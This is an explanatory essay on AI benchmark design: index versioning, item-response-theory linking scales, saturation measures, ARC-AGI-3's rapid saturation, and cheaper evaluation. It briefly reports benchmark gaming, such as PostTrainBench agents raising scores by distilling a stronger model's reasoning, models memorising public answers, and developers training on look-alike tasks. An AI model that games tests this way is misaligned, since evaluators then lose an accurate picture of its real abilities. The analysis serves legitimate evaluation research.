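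Longer tasks cost more to run. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, in which models work on their own for weeks to rebuild existing programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best score in July was 56%. Evaluators have to wait weeks for a result and can run fewer repeat attempts, which leaves them less certain of the score. Long tasks are also not necessarily difficult. On GraphWalks, which requires a model to keep track of a large amount of text at once, Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 80%, while earlier models had scored below 40%.

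If designers include tasks that are hard to grade, they need people who can judge the work. One of Epoch AI's examples of such a task is to analyse a dataset and write a publishable article about it. Designers can sometimes borrow judges from an existing institution. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' solutions. Epoch AI suggests doing the same with research conferences, law reviews and short-story contests. This saves designers from inventing a marking scheme, but the institution sets the timetable, and a developer about to release a model may not be able to wait for an annual contest.

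The remaining option is to set tasks beyond what human experts can do, which removes the usual standard of comparison. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems collects mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve but whose solutions a program can check. Such problems are hard to find, and each is better treated as a case study than as one item in a percentage score. A problem also loses most of its value as a test once somebody publishes the solution. Optimisation tasks avoid some of these difficulties. AlgoTune, for example, measures how much a model can speed up numerical programs, so scores can keep rising after a model passes the best human result.

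This is an argument for more complicated tasks, not for more of them. A designer could give up one element and still have a small suite, as the furniture test shows. But a model that reads diagrams well may still lose track of what it is doing in a three-week project or write an article that no editor would accept. A suite needs several kinds of task to find all of these weaknesses. Sha and Zhao's results suggest that this sort of variety adds more information than another academic subject would. It also costs more, because image tests, long software projects and human judging share little equipment or labour.

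Epoch AI wants designers to keep using reasoning tests alongside long practical projects. When a model fails at such a project, the overall result does not show whether it reasoned badly, misread an image or forgot an instruction. A shorter test of reasoning alone can help find the cause, so some simple benchmarks are useful even in a suite built around difficult practical work.

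## The case for replacing parts while keeping one scale

The benchmarks in a suite that mixes short reasoning tests with long practical projects don't all stop being useful at the same time. Maintainers can replace each one when it fails and keep the others, which gives them much of the breadth of a large suite without rebuilding the whole thing. But results from before and after a replacement are hard to compare. When a hard test replaces an easy one, every model's average falls even though no model has become worse. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4 of its Intelligence Index in January 2026, for example, the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to VentureBeat.

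Supporters of this third design therefore link the tests statistically by estimating how hard each one is and putting old and new results on one scale.

### Version 5 of the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of the index on 27 October. The index is a weighted average of nine tests, of which four were kept from version 4.3, three are revised versions of earlier tests, and two are new. The weights below come from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. A private test is one whose tasks or answers are secret.

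| Category | Test | What models have to do | Weight | Status | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long business projects | 15% | Kept | Yes |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Automate work in office software | 5% | Kept | Yes |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long documents | 5% | Kept | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Write changes that a software project would accept | 15% | New | Yes |
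| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complex work through text commands | 10% | Kept | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research work through text commands | 15% | New | No |
| | CritPt v2 | Research-level physics | 10% | Revised | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recall facts without inventing any | 15% | Revised | Yes |
| | HLE-Diamond | Expert questions in many fields | 10% | Revised | No |

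New and revised tests carry 65% of the weight, so the firm changed most of the index at once. It also removed GDPval-AA, which covers work from 44 occupations; SciCode, which tests scientific programming; and AA-LCR, which tests reasoning about long documents. It had repaired all three less than eight weeks earlier, in September's version 4.2 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). That release corrected errors in AA-LCR's answer key, stopped SciCode's grader from failing code that was slow but correct, and adjusted GDPval-AA's rating scale. Separate parts are easy to replace, but maintainers can still waste effort repairing a part they are about to discard.

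Maintainers also have to decide when to make a change. Artificial Analysis held back updates during several major model launches to keep its index stable, then brought some of the planned changes forward because models were improving so quickly. These included dropping GPQA Diamond, which the best models had saturated.

Private tests and held-out answers made up 20% of the index in version 4.1, 40% in version 4.2 and 60% in version 5. Secrecy limits contamination, but it also stops outsiders from checking the tasks for faults the way OpenAI checked SWE-bench Verified. As a compromise, the firm offers a public sample of AA-Omniscience questions, adjusted so that models perform about as well on it as on the private set.

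### Why one gap grew from 3 points to 12

Open-weight models are those whose developers publish the trained parameters, so that anyone can run them. The best model led the best open-weight model by 3 points in version 4.3 and by 12 in version 5, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46. The versions came out less than eight weeks apart, and open-weight models can hardly have fallen that far behind in that time.

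Version 5 spreads scores out more, which explains part of the change. The difference between scores at the lowest and highest effort settings rose from 10 points to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 20 to 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. If version 5 stretched the gap between open-weight models and the leader by the same factors, 3 points would have become about 4 to 6. This estimate is rough, because the new tests may reward extra effort more than they reward a better model.

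Most of the rest seems to come from what the new tests measure. On HLE-Diamond, Opus 5.5 scored 68% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 37%, which adds 3.1 points to the overall gap at the test's 10% weight. Terminal-Bench-Science adds about 3.8 points (59% against 34%) and CritPt adds 1.6 (61% against 45%). FrontierCode adds at least 2.7, because even the best open-weight model was 18 points behind Opus 5.5. These four tests, all new or revised, account for about 11 of the 12 points.

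The other five tests carry half the weight but together add only about 1 point to the gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every other model on one of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0. An index of those five alone would probably show a gap of a few points at most.

The 12-point gap may still be right. Version 4.3 may have missed a real weakness, and a laboratory that wants help with research should care about the new tests. But the size of the gap depends heavily on which tests the firm chose. It also depends on which models count as open, because Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The best model with available weights scored 32, which is 26 points behind Opus 5.5.

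Going back to a single fixed set of tests would not solve the problem. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls that approach a mistake because "every benchmark is a product of a particular era". In April 2026, CAISI expressed the gap in time instead, estimating that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind the best models. A lag in months is easier to interpret than a lag in points, but it requires a scale on which evaluators can compare models from different dates.

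### How the link works

Examiners face a similar problem when students sit different exams, and they solve it with a method called item response theory. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the method to AI models. They assume that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is its slope. If *C* equals *D*, the model should score 50%. The score rises towards 100% as *C* increases above *D*, and a larger *a* makes it rise faster.

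Maintainers can find the difficulty and slope of a new test by running it on models whose capability they already know. Suppose a model with *C* at 4 scores 27% and a model with *C* at 5 scores 50%. The 50% score means that *D* is 5, and the 27% score then means that *a* is about 1. With more than two models, usually no values fit every score exactly, so the maintainers take the ones that fit best. Ho and colleagues instead estimate every capability, difficulty and slope at the same time.

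Two models can therefore be placed on the same scale without taking the same test, as long as other models' scores connect their tests. The team had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations.

To place a model on the scale from a single score *s*, one turns the formula round:

*C* = *D* + ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) / *a*

Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 2, its replacement has a difficulty of 5, and both have a slope of 1. The table shows what different scores on the old test imply. The last column gives the approximate change in *C* if the old score is wrong by one percentage point.

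| Score on old test | Capability *C* | Predicted score on new test | Effect of a one-point error on *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 5% | 0.04 |
| 80% | 3.39 | 17% | 0.06 |
| 95% | 4.94 | 49% | 0.21 |
| 97% | 5.48 | 62% | 0.34 |

If two models score 95% and 97% on the old test, the link predicts that they will be 13 points apart on the new one. If the old test has 500 tasks, that prediction is based on a difference of ten tasks, which could be due to chance. An error of one point matters about five times as much at 95% as at 50%.

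Faulty tasks cause even larger errors. If 3% of the old test's tasks are impossible, a model that scores 95% has solved about 98% of the solvable tasks. Its capability is then about 5.86 instead of 4.94, and its predicted score on the new test is 70% instead of 49%.

Epoch AI accounts for both problems in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the same formula. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model enters the index only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI also rescales scores on tests with a known error rate, according to its *Included benchmarks*. In the first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, 43% of the problems in the main tiers had errors, so the highest possible score was 57% and a raw score of 50% counts as about 88%.

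Very low scores are also a poor basis for a link. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

A new test therefore has to be in use before the old one saturates, and it can't be too much harder. In the example, a model scores below 90% on the old test if its capability is under about 4.2, and above 10% on the new test if its capability is over about 2.8. Only models between those values get useful scores on both. If the new test had a difficulty above about 6.4, no model would get useful scores on both, and the maintainers would need a third test of intermediate difficulty to connect the other two.

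A test with a shallow slope leaves more time for the changeover. Epoch AI compares two equally difficult benchmarks, ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks). A model needs to gain about 13 points on the ECI to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML. The best ECI score rose by 52 points between March 2023 and November 2026. At that average pace, the best models would go from 20% to 80% in about 11 months on ARC-AGI and about two and a half years on WeirdML.

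A shallow slope makes a test less precise. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that a test whose questions vary widely in difficulty has few questions at any one level, so its results are noisier. Maintainers can compensate by adding questions, but that costs money.

### Two published scales

The ECI covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI adds new benchmarks but keeps old ones such as MMLU, which the best models saturated long ago, because they still provide information about older models. The scale has no natural zero or maximum, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two, with an uncertainty range.

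Past scores on such a scale can change slightly. Epoch AI recalculates the whole ECI when it adds models and benchmarks, which can shift earlier scores by a few points, according to Globaia, a website that charts the progress of AI. Globaia used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index for its main chart until November 2026, then switched to the ECI because Artificial Analysis had scored only the newest models on version 5 of its index and the chart could no longer go back to 2023. The new chart runs from GPT-4, at 122, to Claude Fable 5.2, at 174.

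Artificial Analysis now has its own linked scale, the Progress Index, which it launched on the same day as version 5 of its Intelligence Index. It describes the Progress Index as a scale "that stays consistent over time". It too uses item response theory, so readers can compare models released years apart. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* page uses the Progress Index to chart progress over time and the Intelligence Index to rank current models. This lets the firm change the tests and weights in its ranking without interrupting the long-term record, but readers have to understand two numbers with similar names.

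The firm also has to stop new models from changing old results. AA-Briefcase uses Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess, so a model gains points when graders prefer its work to another model's. An unchanged model's rating can therefore move when new models are added. Raschka explains in *AA Intelligence Index* that the firm freezes the rating used in a model's official total, although the rating on the model's page can still change.

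A continuous scale lets researchers study questions that a series of separate rankings can't settle, such as whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. But when Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting such changes on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations, which then need to be confirmed with other evidence.

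In this case, METR's measurements provide some other evidence, because growth in the length of tasks AI agents can complete also sped up in 2024, though by only 40%.

The choice of models can matter as much as the choice of tests. METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI to examine whether the company's progress had sped up. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic's models improved by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast. When METR included other companies' models, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. METR thinks the lower figure may be closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025. But it may be too low if those competitors had tuned their earlier models to the benchmarks. When tests are linked into one scale, such tuning affects the scale too.

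### One number for many abilities

The formula gives each model a single capability score, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Their results show where it fails. Claude models again stood out, doing better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

Ho and colleagues defend the simplification by arguing that it predicts well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models, though the team had fitted it to the same scores. A fairer test used METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans when a model is predicted to succeed at it half the time. The team fitted the relationship between capability and time horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. Capability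 accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. However, METR's tasks are mostly about software, so this is weak evidence of how well one number would predict success in areas such as writing or medicine.

Replacing tests makes the problem worse, because the meaning of the scale can change without any visible break. Suppose the maintainers replace a maths test with a coding test. They will fit a difficulty and slope for the new test, and the line on the chart will continue smoothly. But a company that specialises in coding will move up, and readers may think its models have improved in general. Since benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together, the effect will often be small for the average model. It will be largest for the specialised models that an average already describes badly.

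Maintainers can limit this drift by replacing each test with one that measures something similar. Artificial Analysis gives each of its four categories a quarter of the weight, as it did in version 4, so adding a coding test cannot make coding count for more. But the categories can change too, as when version 5 replaced the one for agents with one for knowledge work.

A linked index has no such protection unless its designers add it. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the result, even though the questions would be the same. A field therefore counts for more if it has more tests. The team suggests that users choose their own set of benchmarks or give more weight to the ones they trust. It also suggests that future versions estimate several abilities for each model, which would take more data because models would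 need enough tests in common for each ability.

### Choosing tasks that models fail

Maintainers often make a replacement harder by removing tasks that current models can do. CritPt v2 has 70 physics questions, but the Intelligence Index uses 40 of them. Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven frontier models had each solved in all five attempts.

This saves 150 attempts per model and loses almost nothing when comparing those seven. Each of them would gain the same 30 correct answers on the full test, so their order would not change. Luck probably did not affect the choice much either. If every model solved a question 90% of the time, the chance of 35 successes in a row would be about 2.5%.

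Removing easy questions can exaggerate a weaker model's disadvantage or hide part of it. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the 40 remaining questions and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both models solved all 30 of the easier questions, the gap on the full test would be only about 15 points. But if Kimi failed more than eight of the 30 and GPT-6 Astra failed none, the gap would be larger on the full test than on the short one.

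A stricter rule could also change how the models rank. Suppose two equally capable models each fail a different random half of 100 questions, and a designer keeps only the 50 that the first model failed. The first model would then score 0% and the second about 50%. A statistical link would not correct this, because its formula gives each question the same difficulty for every model. The designer could avoid the bias by selecting questions with one group of models and comparing a different group, or by removing only questions that every model solves.

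Artificial Analysis took the second approach with CritPt, though that approach protects only the models used in the selection. The firm also lists the full 70-question version outside the index, where a weaker model can still get credit for the easier questions.

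## How quickly tests lose their value, and whether design can slow it

The choice between small suites, broad suites and suites with replaceable parts depends heavily on how long a test stays useful. If every test loses its value within months regardless of design, designers should build the suite they can replace fastest. If good design can extend a test's useful life by years, they should put more resources into each test.

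Individual cases can support either view. GPQA, which was carefully prepared, stayed useful for about two years, while models' scores rose through most of SWE-Bench Pro's range in eight months. But the two tests appeared in different years and cover different skills, so preparation may not explain the difference.

### A survey of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues looked for design features associated with saturation. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports on new models that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports, used only text, and had clear scoring rules and a reasonably current leaderboard. They then added some from highly cited papers and some of types that were scarce in the sample, such as multilingual tests, for a total of 60. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, authorship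 and other properties.

To measure saturation, the team took the gap between the best model's score, *s*₁, and the fifth-best model's, *s*₅, and divided it by the gap's standard error, which is the amount it would typically vary by chance:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

Here *n* is the number of test items. The index *S* is close to 1 when chance could easily explain the gap and close to 0 when the gap is large. The usual standard error divides by *n*, but Akhtar's team used √*n* because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have looked unsaturated almost automatically.

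Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 89%. With 400 items, the standard error is about 0.093, *R* is about 0.32 and saturation, *S*, is about 0.90. With 10,000 items, the standard error falls to 0.041, *R* rises to 0.72 and *S* falls to about 0.59. The team called saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9, so the same two scores indicate very high saturation on the smaller test but moderate saturation on the larger one.

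Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the previous two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old. The team also tested six hypotheses about what makes a benchmark last.

| Expected to resist saturation | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Private tests | 4 private, 56 public | No meaningful difference |
| Several languages | 16 multilingual, 44 English-only | Less saturated, but 16 months younger on average |
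| Human authorship | Expert, crowdsourced and synthetic | Expert-curated tests did better than others of similar age |
| Open-ended answers | 31 open-ended, 28 fixed-choice | No meaningful difference |
| Youth and low popularity | All 60 | Older tests somewhat more saturated; popularity unimportant after allowing for age |
| Varied wording | 46 varied, 14 built from templates | No significant difference (*p* = 0.10) |

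When Akhtar and colleagues put all the properties into one statistical model, age and test size had the most consistent effects. They conclude that designers should not count on secrecy or open-ended answers alone to keep a test useful.

### Problems with the index

The figure of 29 out of 60 depends on the choice of √*n*. When the team used *n* instead, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, and when they ignored test size, 23.3% did. In the example with 400 items, the index is 0.90 with √*n*, 0.12 with *n* and 0.99 with no allowance for size. The order of the benchmarks barely changed, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.88, so the index is a reasonable guide to which tests are more saturated than others, but a poor guide to how many are saturated.

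The advantage of large tests is partly built into the formula. For any two scores, a larger *n* makes *R* larger and *S* smaller. Larger tests do let evaluators detect smaller differences. By the usual formula, two models near 90% must be about 4 points apart for a 400-item test to separate them reliably, but less than 1 point apart for a 10,000-item test. But adding items of the same difficulty does not stop models from nearing the maximum score. Researchers could check whether large tests last longer for any other reason by repeating the comparison with the version of the index that ignores size.

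The index can also classify a test as saturated when it is still too hard for models. Akhtar and colleagues define saturation as a tight cluster of models near the test's ceiling, but they use the best score so far as the ceiling, so any tight cluster at the top of the leaderboard counts. LiveBench, a general test that its maintainers regularly refresh, gets 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%. A 400-item test on which the best model scored 5% and the fifth-best 4% would get about 0.98. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and note that a new kind of model may end it, but their count of 29 saturated tests doesn't separate stagnant tests from those on which models score near the true maximum. Some of the youngest benchmarks may be in the count because models can hardly do them.

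A saturated test can also be mistaken for an unsaturated one, because an old leaderboard can keep showing a wide gap after developers stop submitting models. The team gives BIG-bench Hard as one of two examples of expert-curated tests that remain unsaturated despite long exposure, but it had saturated and dropped out of reports on new models by early 2025. The recent history of the other example, ARC-AGI, is no more encouraging, as described below. The finding in favour of expert curation may still be right, but these two examples are weak support for it.

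The effect of age is also uncertain. The youngest and oldest groups differ by 11.6 points, and the team reports that the trend is not statistically significant by itself. If each group had about 20 benchmarks, the margin of error on that difference would be about 31 points. The way the team chose benchmarks may also hide some ageing. A test that failed within months would be unlikely to appear in five developers' reports or to have a current leaderboard, so the old tests in the sample are probably ones that lasted unusually well. Because the team examined every benchmark at a single moment, the survey can't show how long a benchmark typically lasts.

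Akhtar and colleagues also recommend regular updates. They praise the full BIG-bench and Dynabench, which collects new questions that current models get wrong, but neither is among the 60 tests. Two regularly updated tests in that group, LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, get 0.99 and 0.77. Replacing questions removes those whose answers have leaked, but a better model will answer the new ones just as easily if they are no harder.

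### Whether secrecy helps

With only four private benchmarks, the survey had little chance of detecting a benefit from secrecy. Even if secrecy halved the share of highly saturated benchmarks from 48% to 24%, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least two of the four private benchmarks were highly saturated, which would look like no benefit. Researchers would need about 60 private and 60 public benchmarks to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving.

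Exposure can ruin a test, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. Communications of the ACM reports that models do far worse on SWE-bench-Live, a newer version with tasks collected after the models' training data ends. The new tasks might be harder, but contamination is a likely explanation. The saturation index would not reveal contamination, which can either widen or narrow the gap between models.

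A developer can also weaken a private test without seeing any of its tasks. This happened with the ARC-AGI series, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Each task in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, kept the official test tasks secret but published similar ones for practice.

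The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how developers could exploit that similarity. They could have a model invent and solve similar tasks, check the solutions automatically, train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat. After millions of such tasks, little in the private ones would be new to the model. The foundation believes that this happened to both versions, whether or not any developer intended it. As evidence, it cites a test in which the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the number 3 to green and 6 to magenta. This is ARC-AGI's colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The model had clearly been exposed to ARC-AGI material before, although this does not show how much it gained from it.

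For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the private tasks harder than the public ones and deliberately designed the two sets to have little overlap in how they work. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public tasks and 110 private ones, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for each private one.

### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November 2026

Each ARC-AGI-3 task is a small puzzle game. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions. It has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning, then use that knowledge through a series of harder levels. A model's score on a completed level is roughly

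(human number of actions / model's number of actions)²

A model that takes 20 actions on a level where the human baseline is 10 scores 25%. The foundation stops a model after five times the human number of actions, so each completed level scores at least about 4%.

The foundation set up its own game studio and had 486 members of the public try 414 candidate games. Ten people attempted each game, and the foundation considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level. Participants received a basic fee of $115 to $140 a session, which would total about $56,000 to $68,000 if each person came once, not including the cost of the studio's work. The first preview came out in July 2025, eight months before the launch.

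ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March with the summary "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The next models did no better. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ddxgz in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% on the official setup by the end of July.

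Then one new model, GPT-6 Astra, nearly solved the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on a second one in September. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to score 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). That score was also on the second setup, and on the standard one it scored 70.3%, a figure from ARC Prize that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

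The two setups differ in what a model retains between moves. On the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. The second setup, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued in July that the official setup limited its model's performance. ARC Prize replied that a common setup makes the comparison fair, and since September it has published results from both setups.

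The adapter result is probably the better measure of what the newest models can do, because the adapter uses features that the developer built for the model. By that measure, ARC-AGI-3 lasted a little over five months, which is shorter than the time between its first preview and its launch. The standard setup, which is for comparing models under identical conditions, still leaves about 30 points above GPT-6.2 Astra's score.

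Leaked answers don't seem to explain the rise. The foundation's public contest uses a separate set of 55 secret games, and contestants' systems run without internet access. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the research group Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. The same group had won the preview contest in August 2025 with 12.58%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard. It ran an open model on a single graphics card for nine hours, with no training on the test games, and kept files of the rules it had confirmed or ruled out. Contestants build such systems specifically for these games, so their scores are weaker evidence of general ability, but they do show that systems can score this high without leaked answers. Keeping the games secret helped make the scores believable, but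 it didn't make the test last.

The two earlier versions lasted longer, though designers took more precautions with each new one.

| Version | Launch | Typical human time per task | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 30 seconds | About 20% (2020 contest) | 53.5% (2024 contest) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 5 minutes | 24% (2025 contest) | 91.25% (2026 contest) |
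| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 8 minutes | 0.5% (best model at launch) | 99.9% (September 2026, with adapter) |

The first version stayed useful for about five years, until reasoning models arrived. According to ARC Prize, the best commercial model had reached only 37.6% on the second version in December 2025, but ddxgz describes that version as almost saturated by March 2026. Three tests from one organisation are not enough to separate the effect of design from that of faster AI progress, but they do show that better design did not offset whatever made the tests lose their value sooner.

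The way scores rose on ARC-AGI-3 also makes it hard to predict when the test will lose its value. Once a model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, so its score on a game can jump from almost nothing to nearly full marks. GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to solve games long before they could solve them efficiently.

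One new model can saturate several tests at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model also saturated FrontierMath's hardest tier, scoring 98%, and the cybersecurity test ExploitBench, scoring 100%. Maintainers who plan to replace a suite's tests one at a time may therefore have to replace several together.

### Starting far beyond current models

Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, advises designers to make tests extremely hard so that they stay useful for longer. In El Filali and Bedar's summary of his advice, the best models should score between 0.1% and 10% at launch, and a test on which they already score 80% is no longer useful. Press even proposes aiming for "-200%", meaning tasks so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero.

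The capability formula used to link tests supports part of this. On a test with slope *a*, a model's capability has to rise by about 4.4/*a* to take its score from 10% to 90%. If the score starts at 80%, capability has to rise by only about 0.8/*a* to reach 90%, less than a fifth as much.

But the test's difficulty, *D*, doesn't appear in either figure, so if progress is steady, harder tasks postpone the useful period without lengthening it. A test that starts at 0.1% needs a rise of about 4.7/*a* to reach 10%, which would take slightly longer than going from 10% to 90%. A score near zero shows that models lack an ability, which may be all that a safety team wants to know. But such scores are little help in judging which model is better, as with the 0.43% and 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3.

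A shallower slope keeps a test useful for longer, as with WeirdML, so designers may gain more time by mixing easy and hard tasks than by making every task harder.

In a post from June, Press (2026) also addresses the worry about public tests, arguing that scores of about 0% at launch show that models have not memorised the answers. That is a good argument about the models that exist at launch, but it doesn't cover models whose developers collect training data after the test comes out. GPT-5.2's recitation of the Django repair shows that such models can memorise answers.

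In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, a benchmark researcher who writes as shash42 objects to aiming for low scores at launch. One easy way to get them is to run a strong model on a draft test and delete every question it solves. Some of the remaining questions will be ones the model missed by bad luck, so the next model's score will rise faster than its ability. The test therefore looks harder at launch but loses some of its useful life.

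shash42 argues that designers should ask how someone could raise the score without gaining the intended skill. Models can answer at least half of the questions in MMMU-Pro, a test of image understanding, without seeing the images. PostTrainBench tests whether AI can do AI research by giving an agent ten hours to improve a small model. In most runs, the two leading agents trained the small model on reasoning written by a stronger one, which does not help a developer whose model is already the strongest.

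Designers can look for such shortcuts before release by training a small model on similar tasks, or by asking a coding agent how it would raise the score. If designers remove the shortcuts, developers have to improve the real skill, which should take longer. Nobody has measured how much longer, but the check takes so little work that even the builder of a short-lived test could run it.

### What would settle the dispute

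The evidence so far favours planning for tests to lose their value quickly, at least when a program can grade them. The ARC-AGI series and FrontierMath combined hard tasks, expert design and secrecy, but the latest models still overtook them. However, famous tests attract the most effort from developers, so an obscure one might last longer.

Researchers could better measure how quickly benchmarks lose their value, and whether design can slow the loss, by tracking every benchmark from its launch, including those that nobody adopted. For each one, they would record its design, what it cost to build and each leading model's score on a fixed setup. They would decide in advance what counts as failure, for instance when the top five models all score above 90% and can no longer be told apart. They would also record the cause of each failure, because contamination and faulty grading call for different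 remedies from saturation. Benchmarks that are still useful would stay in the analysis, counted as having lasted at least this long, just as medical survival studies include patients who are still alive.

Experiments would separate the effect of a test's design from the effect of its timing. To test secrecy, a designer could write 1,000 tasks, publish a random half and see whether new models do better on the published half. To test whether more careful work makes a test last longer, two teams could build tests of the same skill at the same time, one for $20,000 and one for $100,000. The expensive test would have to last more than five times as long to cost less per month to build, so if the cheap one lasted six months, the expensive one would need to last more than two and a half years. If a single new model saturated both, the extra $80,000 would have made the scores more reliable without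 making the test last longer.

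## What breadth costs and how much of it can be cut

Building a test is a one-time cost, but running it costs money for every new model, and again for every extra scaffold and repeat attempt. A broad suite multiplies these running costs. They count less against breadth if a small part of the suite gives the same results as the whole. A small part is usually enough to rank models on short questions, but researchers have found much less that they can safely cut from tests of long agent tasks and rare dangers.

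### Short questions

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a cost survey from the EvalEval Coalition, estimates that running HELM, Stanford's broad 2022 suite, on 30 models cost roughly $100,000 in total. Testing one model through its developer's paid online service cost between $85 and $10,926.

Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, tested how much of this computing was needed to rank the models. They took HELM's results for 37 models, repeatedly drew random samples of its questions and checked whether the order changed. They then designed a procedure that gives each new model a short test and uses more questions only for models that look strong. It produced nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less computing.

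The ranking survived partly because it was never very precise. Neighbouring models often swapped places even when Perlitz's team used every question, so HELM could not reliably identify the best model. A quarter of the computing was enough to keep the error rate below 5% for models two places apart. The team also found that removing questions within a subject did little harm, but removing whole subjects changed the ranking so much that they call the practice "ill-advised".

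Choosing the questions carefully allows a smaller sample. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, reduced MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100. In one version of their method, they start with a record of which questions earlier models answered correctly, so that each question becomes a row of ones and zeros with one digit per model. A program sorts the rows into 100 groups with similar patterns, and the researchers keep the question nearest the centre of each group. A new model answers only those 100, and its estimated score is

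estimated score = Σ *wᵢyᵢ*

Here *yᵢ* is 1 if the model answers question *i* correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and *wᵢ* is the share of all questions that are in question *i*'s group. A question that represents 280 of the 14,000 therefore counts for 2%.

This assumes that questions which earlier models got right or wrong together will follow the same pattern for the new model, which may not hold if that model specialises in one field. A more robust version uses item response theory, the method behind the linked scales, to group questions by their difficulty and the abilities they require. It also predicts the new model's answers to the questions it was not given. The best version came within 1.9 percentage points of the full MMLU score on average.

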